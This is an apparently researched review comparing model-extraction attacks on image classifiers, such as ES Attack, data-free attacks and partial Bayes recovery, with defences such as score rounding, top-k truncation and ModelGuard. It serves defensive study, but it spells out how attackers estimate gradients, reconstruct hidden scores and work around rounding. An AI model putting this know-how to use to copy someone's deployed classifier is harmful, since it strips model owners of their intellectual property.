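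The same experiment shows that deleting small scores harms the copy much less than falsifying them. Rounding sets small scores to zero, so at worst the copy learns to be as certain as it would from labels alone. The defense in *ADS-C* raises the scores of wrong classes, and a copy trained on those scores becomes far worse than one trained without them.

### What a more careful attacker would lose

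Orekondy and colleagues trained their copies on the scores as returned. Engineers who distill models often soften the teacher's scores first. They divide the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities, which makes small scores larger. Softened scores can reveal which wrong classes the teacher ranks highest, even when its original score for the right class is close to 1.

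An attacker who does not see the logits can still apply temperature scaling to exact scores by raising each score to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a confident target gives its second-ranked class a score of 0.0000008 and its top class nearly all the rest. At a temperature of 4, the second-ranked class rises to about 0.03, which is large enough to influence training.

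Rounding prevents an attacker from softening scores that it reduces to zero, because zero stays zero whatever power it is raised to. Top-k truncation has the same effect on the scores it deletes, although the second-highest score can still be softened if k is at least 2. Two-decimal rounding reduced the copy's accuracy by 1%, but this was measured for an attacker who was not making full use of exact scores. An attacker who softened them might lose more, but only if softening had improved the copy. Neither *Knockoff Nets* nor the re-evaluation tested softening and rounding together.

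### Which images attackers can get

The results above depend heavily on whether the attacker has images like the target's, and researchers still make different assumptions about this. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, describes attackers as typically having little or no access to the target's training data, so they must use other images or generate their own. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two attacks, but gives the attacker a fifth of the data set that the target's training data comes from.

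Atli and colleagues consider the second assumption realistic because attackers who know the target's task can find suitable images through search engines or buy them from data vendors. This seems right for common subjects such as cats and trucks, and an attacker who collects such photographs would probably lose little if the service returned only labels. Images of rare diseases or industrial defects are harder to obtain. An attacker who wants to copy a classifier for those may have to send unrelated photographs, in which case the second, third and fourth scores are useful, and a service that truncates its answers to the top five still returns them.

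## Attacks that generate their own queries

Copying a classifier can work poorly with unrelated images. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate, using up to 50,000 images from other sources. Images from the similar CIFAR-100 collection produced a copy that was 93.5% accurate, while house numbers gave 66.6% and handwritten digits 37.2%. Random noise gave 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

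An attacker without suitable images can generate them. In a data-free attack, the attacker first sends the target noise and trains a rough copy on the answers. They then design images that should teach the copy more, send those, retrain the copy, and repeat. (A related attack, a variant of which Tang and colleagues used to test ModelGuard, starts from a few real images and alters them.)

To improve an image, attackers need a gradient, a list of how much some quantity would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. They can calculate gradients exactly for their own copy, because they know its parameters. For the target, they have to estimate gradients by changing an image slightly and comparing the scores. Rounding interferes with these estimates much more than with the gradients calculated from the copy.

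### Designing images with the copy

*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses only the copy's gradients. In its more successful version, the attacker draws a random list of ten scores that sum to 1, for example 0.4 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and the rest spread over other classes. They start with a noise image and adjust its pixels in 30 steps until the copy gives roughly those scores. They do this for a set of images, send the images to the target, and train the copy on the target's answers.

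The attacker repeats this 200 times, or 1,500 times for CIFAR-10. People can't recognize anything in the finished images, but a copy trained on them reached 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when both models were ResNet-18 networks, compared with 11.7% for training on random noise.

The attacker uses the target's scores only to train the copy, so a small rounding error in a score causes a small error in what the copy learns. With ten classes, rounding to two decimals changes the scores by at most 0.05 in total. The scores the attacker requests are also often spread over several classes, so rounding preserves them fairly well.

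### Filling in the hidden scores

Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker notices top-k truncation and compensates by keeping the returned scores and dividing the missing probability evenly among the hidden classes. The table shows the paper's six-class example and what a copy would learn if the attacker trained on the truncated scores without this correction.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 |
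|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Top 2, as returned | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned without filling in | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned after filling in | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Filling in the hidden scores halves the L1 distance between the original scores and those the copy learns, from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the remaining error comes from the fifth class, which had a score of 0.15, because the attacker can't tell that it was more likely than the other three hidden classes.

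The rule works with top-1 truncation too. The attacker would then use 0.50 for the top class and 0.10 for each of the others. The copy would learn how confident the target was, but not which class came second. The rule also never scores a hidden class above a returned one, because the average of the hidden scores cannot exceed the lowest returned score.

### Results of the ES Attack tests

Yuan and colleagues tested two-decimal rounding and top-1 truncation on four targets, each with ten classes. One of the data sets, KMNIST, contains handwritten Japanese characters. Each copy had the same architecture as its target, a ResNet-34 for two of the data sets and a much smaller LeNet-5 for the others.

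| Data set | Target's accuracy | Copy, no defence | Copy, two decimals | Copy, top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.94% | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.93% | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| MNIST | 99.10% | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| KMNIST | 95.67% | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding lowered the copy's accuracy by about half a point on three data sets and seems to have raised it on MNIST. Top-1 truncation lowered the copy's accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on SVHN, even though the attacker filled in the hidden scores. Yuan and colleagues describe the average loss from truncation as only 2.86 points, but this average includes the gains on MNIST and KMNIST.

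They also tested rounding to zero through five decimals on MNIST and KMNIST. Rounding to two or more decimals had no effect on the attack's success. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack, and rounding to zero weakened it further, but they report that the copy still reached over 80% accuracy.

Rounding to zero decimals turns every score into 0 or 1. If the top score is below 0.5, the answer is all zeros and does not reveal the label. This probably happens often in the ES Attack, because many of the requested lists have no score above 0.5. An attacker facing such a service would do better to request images with one dominant class.

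Varying k on the same two data sets made little difference, and the copy did not get worse with fewer scores. This is unsurprising, since even top-1 truncation did no harm there. Yuan and colleagues did not report the same test on CIFAR-10, where truncation did hurt the attack, so it is unknown whether returning a second score would have restored most of the lost 11 points. In the test by Orekondy and colleagues, a second score restored about half of the loss.

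### Why the MNIST gains are doubtful

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty introduced by rounding can sometimes help training slightly. A simpler explanation for MNIST is that the attack on the undefended model had an unlucky run. In another of their tests without a defence, a ResNet-18 copy of a LeNet-5 target reached 98.13% and a LeNet-5 copy of a ResNet-18 target reached 97.28%, both better than the 96.69% obtained with rounding. Rounding and truncation are also very different changes, yet both appeared to improve the MNIST copy by several points, which a poor comparison run would explain.

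Without MNIST, the average loss is 0.48 points for rounding and 4.95 for top-1 truncation. The rounding loss is too small to distinguish from chance. When Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated other data-free attacks five times each in *MISLEADER*, the accuracies of undefended copies had standard deviations between 0.8 and 2.8 points. The 11-point loss on CIFAR-10 is less likely to be due to chance.

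Yuan and colleagues state that rounding raised the copy's accuracy by 0.55 points on average, but the four rows give an average of 0.81. Their average for truncation matches the rows and uses the same undefended accuracies, so the error is probably in one of the accuracies measured with rounding or in the average itself. A one-point misprint in a single row would explain the difference. This hardly matters for the conclusion, since the average is positive only because of MNIST.

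The table lists the best accuracy that the copy reached during the attack. An attacker without test images wouldn't know when to stop and would have to use the last copy. The last copy was on average 0.30 points less accurate with rounding than without it.

### The test could have missed a rise in queries

The attack used about 120 million queries for each of the three easier data sets and about 750 million for CIFAR-10. Based on Amazon's prices, Yuan and colleagues estimate the cost at $30,000 for each easier data set and $187,500 for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the attacker sent 2,000 queries for every image in the original training set.

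With query budgets this large, final accuracy is a poor measure of how many queries the attacker needed. According to Yuan and colleagues, the copy's accuracy levels off after a few of the attack's repetitions. If rounding had delayed this from the 20th repetition to the 100th, the attacker would have needed five times as many queries, but the final accuracy after 200 repetitions could have been the same. The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence that two-decimal rounding does not stop the attacker from eventually making a good copy, but almost no evidence about whether it increases the number of queries the attacker needs.

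The tests also don't cover targets with many classes, where rounding removes more of the information in the confidence scores. They measure only the copy's accuracy on true labels, not how often it agrees with the target.

### Estimating the target's gradient

Truong and colleagues developed an attack that uses small changes in the target's scores, as did Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi independently in *MAZE* (2020). Besides the copy, the attacker trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. The generator learns to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, while the copy learns to agree with the target on those images.

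Training the generator requires the gradient of the disagreement, L, with respect to the image. The attacker estimates it by querying the target with an image x and then with the same image shifted by a tiny distance ε in a random direction u:

g = d × (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε × u

Here d is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Both attacks use a distance of 0.001. Kariyappa and colleagues average estimates from ten random directions, so 11 of every 16 queries train the generator rather than the copy. Truong and colleagues use one direction, and only 2 of every 7 queries train the generator.

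With exact scores, these attacks can produce good copies. Kariyappa and colleagues reached 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, against 92.26% for their target. Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% with 20 million, against 95.5%. But when Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce Kariyappa's attack, they reached only 45.6%, and they warn that their own results may also depend on the choice of settings.

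### A change of 0.003 at two decimals

Suppose the shift raises the target's score for one class by 0.003 and the copy's by 0.002. In this example, the disagreement is the difference between the two scores.

| | Original image | Shifted image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's exact score | 0.611 | 0.614 | +0.003 |
| Copy's score | 0.580 | 0.582 | +0.002 |
| Disagreement, exact | 0.031 | 0.032 | +0.001 |
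| Target's score, two decimals | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Disagreement, rounded | 0.030 | 0.028 | −0.002 |

With exact scores, the attacker sees that the shift increases disagreement, so they train the generator to move in that direction. With rounded scores, only the copy's score appears to change. The attacker concludes that the shift reduces disagreement, so they train the generator to move the other way.

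A change of 0.003 moves a score across a rounding threshold for 30% of possible starting scores, and the returned score then jumps by 0.01. In the example, such a jump would give the correct direction but make the increase in disagreement eight times too large.

Errors in the direction of a gradient estimate harm the attack far more than errors in its size. Truong and colleagues' estimate from a single random direction is crude, but it always points toward greater disagreement between the copy and the original classifier. When they reversed it at random half the time, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%.

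If rounding hides every change in the target's scores, the attacker's estimate depends on the copy alone. The estimated direction would be right about three times in four early in the attack, when the two models may respond to a shift in unrelated ways. As the copy starts to respond like the target, that rate falls toward one in two, as in the failed experiment. Rounding could therefore hurt the attack most when the copy is already fairly good.

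### How many decimals the estimate needs

A change of 0.003 is large for this attack. Suppose the target's score rises by 5 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. With 3,072 pixel values, a random direction is typically about 55 times less steep, so a shift of 0.001 changes the score by only 0.00009. Rounding to two decimals would hide this change about 99% of the time, rounding to three about 91%, and rounding to four about 10%. The estimate would need at least four decimals, while the ES Attack works with two decimals.

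The attacker can compensate with a larger shift. A shift of 0.1 would change the score by about 0.009, which usually shows at two decimals. Each pixel would still change by only about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the estimate might not lose much accuracy. Attackers who recover a network's weights have overcome rounding in a similar way, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* notes.

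Many services would force the attacker to use larger shifts even if they didn't round their scores. An ordinary image file stores each color value as one of 256 levels, and a shift of 0.001 spread over 3,072 values is much too small to move a value to the next level, so the target would receive the same image twice.

Rounding can also interfere with how Truong and colleagues measure disagreement. They compare the models' logits, which they reconstruct by taking the logarithm of each score and subtracting the average of the ten logarithms. If one score rounds to zero, its logarithm is undefined, which makes the average and therefore all ten logits undefined. Substituting a small number for the zero avoids this but introduces an error. If the true score was 0.00001 and the attacker uses 0.0025, the other nine logits each shift by 0.55.

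An attacker could switch to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Kariyappa and colleagues use and which has no difficulty with target scores of zero. When Truong and colleagues tried this measure with exact scores, their copy was 11.4 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 points less accurate on SVHN. These drops roughly indicate how much accuracy an attacker might lose because of zeros without a better way to handle them.

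Top-k truncation should interfere less with the estimates than rounding does. It also creates zeros, but the attacker can fill them in with the even-spread rule. The scores it returns are exact, so the attacker can still see a change as small as 0.00009 in the top score.

### Tests with altered scores and with labels alone

Neither Truong and colleagues nor Kariyappa and colleagues report testing their attack with rounded or truncated scores. Kariyappa and colleagues expect that label-only output would make estimating gradients harder but not necessarily impossible.

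Cheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence in their tests of other defences. One defence randomly changed the target's scores by up to 1.0 in total, at least 20 times as much as two-decimal rounding can change ten scores. With this defence, the accuracy of the copy made by Truong and colleagues' attack fell only from 87.4% to 84.3% on CIFAR-10, but from 58.7% to 41.7% on CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the experiment on reversed directions. If the service added new noise to every answer, the noise should have hidden the tiny differences between neighboring images and made the estimated directions almost random. Perhaps the noise was smaller than the limit, or was similar for similar images. Otherwise, the attack depends less on accurate directions than the earlier experiment suggests, and rounding might barely affect it.

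Cheng and colleagues also tested DFMS-HL, a data-free attack that uses only labels. They copied the same ResNet-34 targets with both attacks, using three architectures for the copy.

| Target's data set | Copy's architecture | Attack with full scores | DFMS-HL, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 75.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 73.9% | 68.9% |
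| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 28.4% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 27.3% | 63.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack produced much better copies with 10 million queries than the attack with full scores did with 200 million. On CIFAR-10, the results were mixed, but the label-only attack used 8 million queries instead of 20 million. Because the two attacks differ in other ways, the table does not measure how much an attack loses without scores. But rounding could give only limited protection, since the label-only attack would still work.

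*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) points out that DFMS-HL is not strictly data-free because it uses prepared pictures of random shapes on colored backgrounds. But a program can draw such pictures without any knowledge of the target's training data, so this requirement would not stop a real attacker.

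## Attackers who reconstruct the missing scores

Most of the attackers described so far trained their copies on rounded or truncated scores as if these were the originals. An attacker who knows how the service alters its answers can instead estimate the original scores and train on the estimates. The even-spread rule in the ES Attack is a simple example. Tang and colleagues worked out the best possible way to recover the scores, then tested approximations of it against one-decimal rounding and label-only output.

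### The best guess

The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the original answers that the service would have turned into the returned one, weighted by how likely each was. Squared error here means the sum of the squared differences between the guessed and original scores. With unlimited computing power, an attacker could alter every possible answer as the service does and store both versions in a table. They could then look up the originals that match each returned answer and take their weighted average.

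Trying to recover the original scores from rounded ones sometimes gains the attacker nothing. If a three-class classifier returns [0.6, 0.3, 0.1], the original could have been [0.57, 0.32, 0.11] or [0.63, 0.28, 0.09], which is equally far off in the opposite direction. Every possible original has an opposite like this, so if the attacker considers them all equally likely, their average is the returned [0.6, 0.3, 0.1].

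Suppose a classifier with 100 classes returns 0.9 for "leopard" and 0 for the other 99. The scores must sum to 1, so the attacker knows that about 0.1 is missing. A copy trained on the returned scores would learn to give "leopard" a score of 1. The attacker can do better by keeping the 0.9 and dividing the missing score among the other classes. If they know that classifiers tend to confuse leopards with tigers and lions, they can give most of it to those two.

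The accuracy of the guess depends on this prior knowledge. In the leopard answer, the scores that rounding removed from the other 99 classes could add up to anything from 0.05 to 0.15. An attacker who treated every possible set of 100 scores as equally likely would guess about 0.85 for "leopard" and 0.0015 for each other class, because there are far more ways to divide 0.15 among 99 classes than to divide 0.05. But a real classifier that is confident about leopards may well have given a score above 0.9.

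The same reasoning applies to truncation. If the attacker has no reason to think one hidden class more likely than another, the best guess spreads the remaining probability evenly among them. With label-only output, the best guess is the target's average scores for pictures with that label, so every picture labeled "leopard" gets the same recovered scores.

### A lower limit on the attacker's error

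The lower limit that Tang and colleagues prove, which rises with the attacker's uncertainty, holds for every recovery method:

expected squared error ≥ (n / 2πe) × e^(2h/n)

Here n is the number of unknown scores, and h is their conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain they remain once the attacker has seen the answer.

For example, a two-class classifier has only one unknown score. If one-decimal rounding leaves that score equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.1, then h = ln 0.1. The formula gives a squared error of at least 0.00059, or a typical error of 0.024. Guessing the middle of the interval gives a typical error of 0.029, so the limit is fairly tight in this case. With two decimals, both typical errors are ten times smaller.

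The calculation has to leave out any score that the attacker can work out exactly, because a single known score reduces the limit to zero. Tang and colleagues include all the scores, but when scores sum to 1, the last one always follows from the others. Strictly speaking, their limit is then zero, but leaving out one score fixes this.

The limit also applies to the recovered scores, not to the accuracy of the copy, since an attacker who cannot recover the scores may still have the right label for every picture.

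### The experiment

Tang and colleagues trained four target image classifiers on Caltech256, CUBS200, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Their attacker sent the target 50,000 photographs from ImageNet or its smaller version, Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker knew the target's architecture and used it for the copy.

They compared seven ways an attacker could use the classifier's answers. The first two trained the copy on the scores as returned or on the labels alone. A third, S4L, also trained the copy to tell how far a picture had been rotated. A fourth averaged the answers for several altered versions of each picture. The other three, D-DAE, D-DAE+ and the partial Bayes attack, tried to recover the original scores.

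The table shows the copy's accuracy when the attacker trained on the answers as returned.

| Data set | Target's accuracy | Full scores | One decimal | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.67% | 83.00% | 79.53% | 72.47% |
| CUBS200 | 82.19% | 71.28% | 63.27% | 49.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 63.59% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 87.32% | 86.91% | 83.51% |

Rounding lowered the copy's accuracy by 8 points on birds, 3.5 on Caltech256, 2.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Each loss was between a tenth and just over a third of the loss from withholding the scores altogether. Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the CIFAR-10 loss could be due to chance. They also tested only one query budget for the photographs, so the experiment does not show whether more queries would have made up for the rounding.

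Rounding probably looks more effective here than it would on ordinary classifiers. Tang and colleagues trained all four targets to give every class the same score on pictures of rooms or house numbers, because another defence in the comparison requires targets that can detect unfamiliar pictures. The attacker's photographs were also unfamiliar, so the targets may have given them unusually flat scores, and rounding removes more information from flat scores than from confident ones.

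The distortion figures suggest that some answers were very flat. On the three targets with at least 100 classes, the largest L1 distortion from rounding was 1.00, the most that one-decimal rounding can cause, which happens when every score rounds to zero. On CIFAR-10, where at least one score must be 0.1 or higher, the largest distortion was 0.43.

### Whether rounding kept the label

Tang and colleagues require a defence to leave the top label unchanged, and they report that rounding meets this requirement. But rounding can create ties for the top score. In their example, [0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31] becomes [0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3], which adds a third class to a two-way tie. If every score rounds to zero, there is no top class.

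The paper's appendix details several other defences but does not explain how the experiments handled ties between rounded scores. The target's accuracy was exactly the same with and without rounding, and so was the accuracy of copies trained on labels alone. The simplest explanation is that the experiments took the label from the unrounded scores. The results would then apply to a service that returns the label separately. A service that returned only the rounded scores would hinder the attacker a little more, because ties would sometimes hide the label, but they would hide it from honest customers too.

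### How much recovery restored

The next table gives the best results across all the attacks. The highest accuracy and the highest agreement may have come from different attacks.

| Data set | Accuracy, full scores | Accuracy, one decimal | Accuracy, label only | Agreement, full scores | Agreement, one decimal | Agreement, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.00% | 81.76% | 75.81% | 87.94% | 86.16% | 78.39% |
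| CUBS200 | 71.28% | 66.33% | 53.33% | 79.67% | 72.52% | 57.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 64.83% | 61.19% | 72.05% | 70.70% | 65.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86% | 87.37% | 86.16% | 89.72% | 89.47% | 88.12% |

Against the best attack, rounding lowered the copy's accuracy by about one point on Caltech256 and CIFAR-100 and by half a point on CIFAR-10. Only the bird classifier kept much protection, with the copy losing 5 points in accuracy and 7 in agreement with the original.

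These figures may overstate what a real attacker can recover. On the first three data sets, the partial Bayes attack produced the most accurate copy of the rounded target. This attack approximates the best guess with a table of a million possible answers. Tang and colleagues filled the table with 20 random variations of the target's true answer to each of the 50,000 photographs. A real attacker doesn't have the true answers, which the attack is supposed to recover.

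Tang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the attacker does not know which true answer belongs to which photograph, and that the variations are spread widely enough to simulate ignorance. But the spread is narrow for targets with many classes. On Caltech256, the varied scores typically differed from a true score of 0.6 by only 0.01, while rounding leaves a range of 0.1. The table therefore contained fairly precise information about the scores the service had hidden.

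D-DAE+ used the same table. The results of the individual methods against one-decimal rounding show how much depends on these two attacks.

| Data set | As returned | Averaging over altered pictures | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 79.53% | 78.75% | 75.20% | 79.59% | 81.76% |
| CUBS200 | 63.27% | 59.27% | 46.10% | 63.91% | 66.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.59% | 64.71% | 62.68% | 63.42% | 64.83% |
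| CIFAR-10 | 86.91% | 87.37% | 86.96% | 86.93% | 86.70% |

On Caltech256 and CUBS200, no attack except the two that used the table beat training on the rounded scores as returned. A realistic attacker therefore probably loses between 1.2 and 3.5 points from rounding on Caltech256 and between 5 and 8 points on CUBS200. Having the table hardly matters on the two CIFAR data sets, because averaging over altered pictures did about as well as the partial Bayes attack or better.

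### Averaging answers over altered pictures

Averaging helped most when the service returned only labels. The attacker made three versions of each photograph by cropping it at random and sometimes flipping it horizontally, then averaged the service's answers. If the service labels two versions "leopard" and one "tiger", the copy trains on two thirds leopard and one third tiger, a rough substitute for the scores the service withheld. *Black-Box Dissector* similarly covers parts of a picture to see which other label appears.

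With label-only output, averaging raised the copy's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.8% on Caltech256, from 49.1% to 53.3% on birds, from 55.5% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.5% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10. This recovered between 20% and 70% of the accuracy the attacker had lost by not seeing scores. However, averaging required three answers per photograph, or 150,000 in total, so the attacks with and without it did not use the same number of queries.

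The extra queries alone do not explain the gain. When the attacker already had full scores, averaging barely helped on the CIFAR data sets and lowered accuracy on the other two, by 5 points on birds. A crop can cut off the part of a bird that identifies it, so the average probably described the whole image less well than the full scores from a single query.

Averaging can also undo some rounding. If a picture's true score is 0.34, the service always returns 0.3. Three slightly different versions of the picture might score 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36, for which the service returns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. These average 0.33, which is closer to the true score. This may be why averaging helped against rounding on the CIFAR data sets. On Caltech256 and birds, any benefit was smaller than the harm from cropping.

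### Why D-DAE often made the copy worse

In D-DAE, an attack that Yanjiao Chen and four colleagues published in 2023, the attacker tries to learn the recovery step from examples. They train several small classifiers, called shadow models, on public data, collect these models' answers, and alter them as the service does. They then train a small neural network to turn the altered answers back into the originals, and apply it to the service's answers. Tang and colleagues used 20 shadow models and a million pairs of altered and original answers.

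When the service rounded its scores, D-DAE lowered the copy's accuracy by 4 points on Caltech256, 17 on birds and 1 on CIFAR-100, and made no difference on CIFAR-10. But it raised the copy's accuracy on all four data sets when the service used Reverse Sigmoid, the defence of Lee and colleagues. On Caltech256, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.8%.

This contrast fits how the two countermeasures work. Reverse Sigmoid mostly moves scores according to a formula, so a network can learn to move them back. Rounding deletes scores, so a network has to fill them in based on its training data, which comes from small shadow models. Those models may be confident about different pictures and confuse different classes than the target does.

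Results from D-DAE+ support this explanation. It uses the same kind of network but trains it on the partial Bayes attack's table, which resembles the target's own answers. This removed the harm, but the copies were hardly better than those trained directly on the rounded scores. Guessing the missing scores poorly can evidently be worse than leaving them at zero.

Reconstructed scores that are good guesses by squared error don't always train a good copy. When the classifier returned only labels, the partial Bayes attack produced a copy of the bird classifier with 33.8% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for training on the labels themselves. Tang and colleagues attribute such failures to the incomplete table. Another possible reason is that the reconstructed scores are an average over all pictures with the same label. For uncertain pictures, that average may be so flat that the copy learns little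 from it.

### Attacks that start from a thousand pictures

Rounding hurt attackers with few pictures much more. In the JBDA-TR attack, the attacker starts with 1,000 real pictures and trains a rough copy on the target's answers. The attacker then uses the copy to calculate how to change each picture so that it looks more like a randomly chosen class, sends the changed pictures to the target, and retrains the copy. Tang and colleagues combined this attack with five of their seven methods, leaving out S4L and averaging.

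| Data set | Full scores | One decimal, as returned | One decimal, partial Bayes | Label only, as returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 63.16% | 44.92% | 54.78% | 29.86% |
| CUBS200 | 28.48% | 10.72% | 15.55% | 11.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.52% | 35.55% | 38.11% | 22.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.50% | 73.38% | 74.46% | 62.55% |

On Caltech256, this attacker lost 18 points because of rounding, compared with 3.5 for the attacker with 50,000 photographs. On birds, training on rounded scores was slightly worse than training on labels.

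Tang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but two causes seem likely. First, a thousand pictures is only about four per class on Caltech256, so the copy depends more on what each answer reveals about the other classes. Second, the attacker uses the copy to design the next pictures, so if rounding makes the first copy worse, the next pictures are less useful too, and the losses can build up. The number of classes probably matters more than whether the attacker generates queries. The ES Attack also designs its queries with the copy, yet two-decimal rounding barely affected it on targets with ten classes, and JBDA-TR likewise lost only 2 points on CIFAR-10.

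Rounding hurts the JBDA-TR attack most, but this is a weak reason to rely on rounding, because anyone who can download ImageNet can avoid that attack. On all four data sets, the attacker with 50,000 photographs did better with labels alone than the JBDA-TR attacker did with full scores.

### Too many possible answers

Rounding is a form of quantization, which replaces many different values with one representative. Label-only output is an extreme form, because all sets of scores with the same top class produce the same output. According to Tang and colleagues, rounding protects poorly because it allows so many distinct outputs (at least 92,378 for ten classes at one decimal place) that each one still reveals a lot about the original scores.

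Their own defence, ModelGuard-S, is a quantizer that allows far fewer answers. It keeps a list of stored answers for each top class. For each new picture, the service returns the first stored answer whose L1 distance from the true one is within a fixed limit. If there is none, it returns the true answer and adds it to the end of the list. In one test, with a limit of 1.5, the lists grew slowly after the first 4,000 queries.

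Returning the first suitable answer rather than the nearest prevents a leak. If the service chose the nearest, a customer who sent a picture twice could get a different answer the second time, because the service had stored a closer one in the meantime. The change would reveal that the true answer lies near the border between the two. Tang and colleagues tested the weaker, nearest-answer version by sending all 50,000 photographs twice. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two answers for those photographs reduced the average recovery error from 0.300 to 0.193.

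With a limit of 1.0, the best copies of a target protected by the quantizer compare with the best copies made from rounded scores and from labels as follows.

| Data set | One-decimal rounding | Adaptive quantizer | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 81.76% | 75.17% | 75.81% |
| CUBS200 | 66.33% | 55.56% | 53.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.83% | 59.74% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.37% | 85.36% | 86.16% |

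The quantizer still returns some scores, but it can protect no better than label-only output because it never changes the label. An attacker can discard the scores, average the labels over altered pictures and get the same copy as from a label-only service. Tang and colleagues did not run this attack against the quantizer, so in their results it appears to protect better than withholding the scores on three of the four data sets. With this attack, the best results against the quantizer would have been at least 75.81% on Caltech256, 61.19% on CIFAR-100 and 86.16% on CIFAR-10.

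The quantizer's advantage over rounding is more convincing. Even when the attacker trained on the answers as returned, the copies were 3 to 10 points more accurate with rounding than with the quantizer. Tang and colleagues had their own defence to promote, though, and the partial Bayes attack may understate how well rounding works in practice because it used the true answers.

Both defences keep distortion to a maximum of 1.0, but they do not distort answers equally. Suppose the true scores are 0.97 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for "fox". Rounding returns 1.0 for "cat" and 0 for the others, a distortion of 0.06. The quantizer could return a stored answer of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a distortion of 0.94, which would be much worse for a customer who relies on the scores. Tang and colleagues compare only the largest distortion, not the average, so part of the quantizer's advantage may come from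 altering most answers more than rounding does. They do measure how the quantizer affects one practical use of the scores, detecting unfamiliar pictures.

### A repetition with new targets

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *QUEEN* while testing their own defence. They used the same data sets, architectures and attacks but trained new targets and copies, so their figures are new measurements. The left half of the table shows results for copies trained on the answers as returned, and the right half shows the best result over all attacks.

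| Data set | Full scores | One decimal | Label only | Best, full scores | Best, one decimal | Best, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.57% | 78.81% | 72.98% | 83.57% | 82.43% | 76.04% |
| CUBS200 | 80.79% | 79.91% | 73.11% | 80.79% | 80.31% | 76.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 62.91% | 54.47% | 66.74% | 66.18% | 61.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 86.77% | 83.78% | 87.42% | 87.45% | 85.24% |

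Results on three of the data sets closely match the earlier ones. On these, rounding lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.7 to 4.8 points when the attacker did not recover the scores, and by about one point or less against the best attack. Averaging over altered pictures again helped the attacker against label-only output on Caltech256 and CIFAR-100. Rounding again hurt JBDA-TR most on Caltech256, cutting its copy's accuracy from 64.7% to 44.2%.

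The bird results are very different. The new target was only 0.2 points more accurate than the old one, but its label-only copy reached 73.1% instead of 49.1%, and rounding lowered copy accuracy by less than a point instead of 8. Chen and colleagues do not explain this. The 17-point loss from using D-DAE on birds also disappeared, although D-DAE still lowered accuracy somewhat on Caltech256. The strongest evidence that one-decimal rounding protects a classifier with many similar classes therefore comes from one of two experiments with conflicting results.

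Some of the other figures in the replication also look doubtful. On CIFAR-10, averaging over altered pictures gave only 65.4% when the service returned full scores, compared with 87.9% in the original study. For JBDA-TR on CIFAR-10, the copies trained on full scores and on labels both have an accuracy of 63.51%, while the copy trained on rounded scores reached 73.55%. The full-score figure is probably a misprint, because the D-DAE attacks reached 74.41% with the same full scores, when they had nothing to recover.

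The repetition is not an independent check of the adaptive quantizer either, because Chen and colleagues tested ModelGuard-W, the other version of Tang and colleagues' defence, which chooses misleading scores instead of quantizing them. They consider it the better version in most cases. In most of the original study's tests, copies were less accurate against ModelGuard-W than against the quantizer, but the partial Bayes attack with 50,000 photographs produced more accurate copies against ModelGuard-W on all four data sets. On Caltech256, that attack raised the copy's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.8%, compared with 75.2% against the quantizer.

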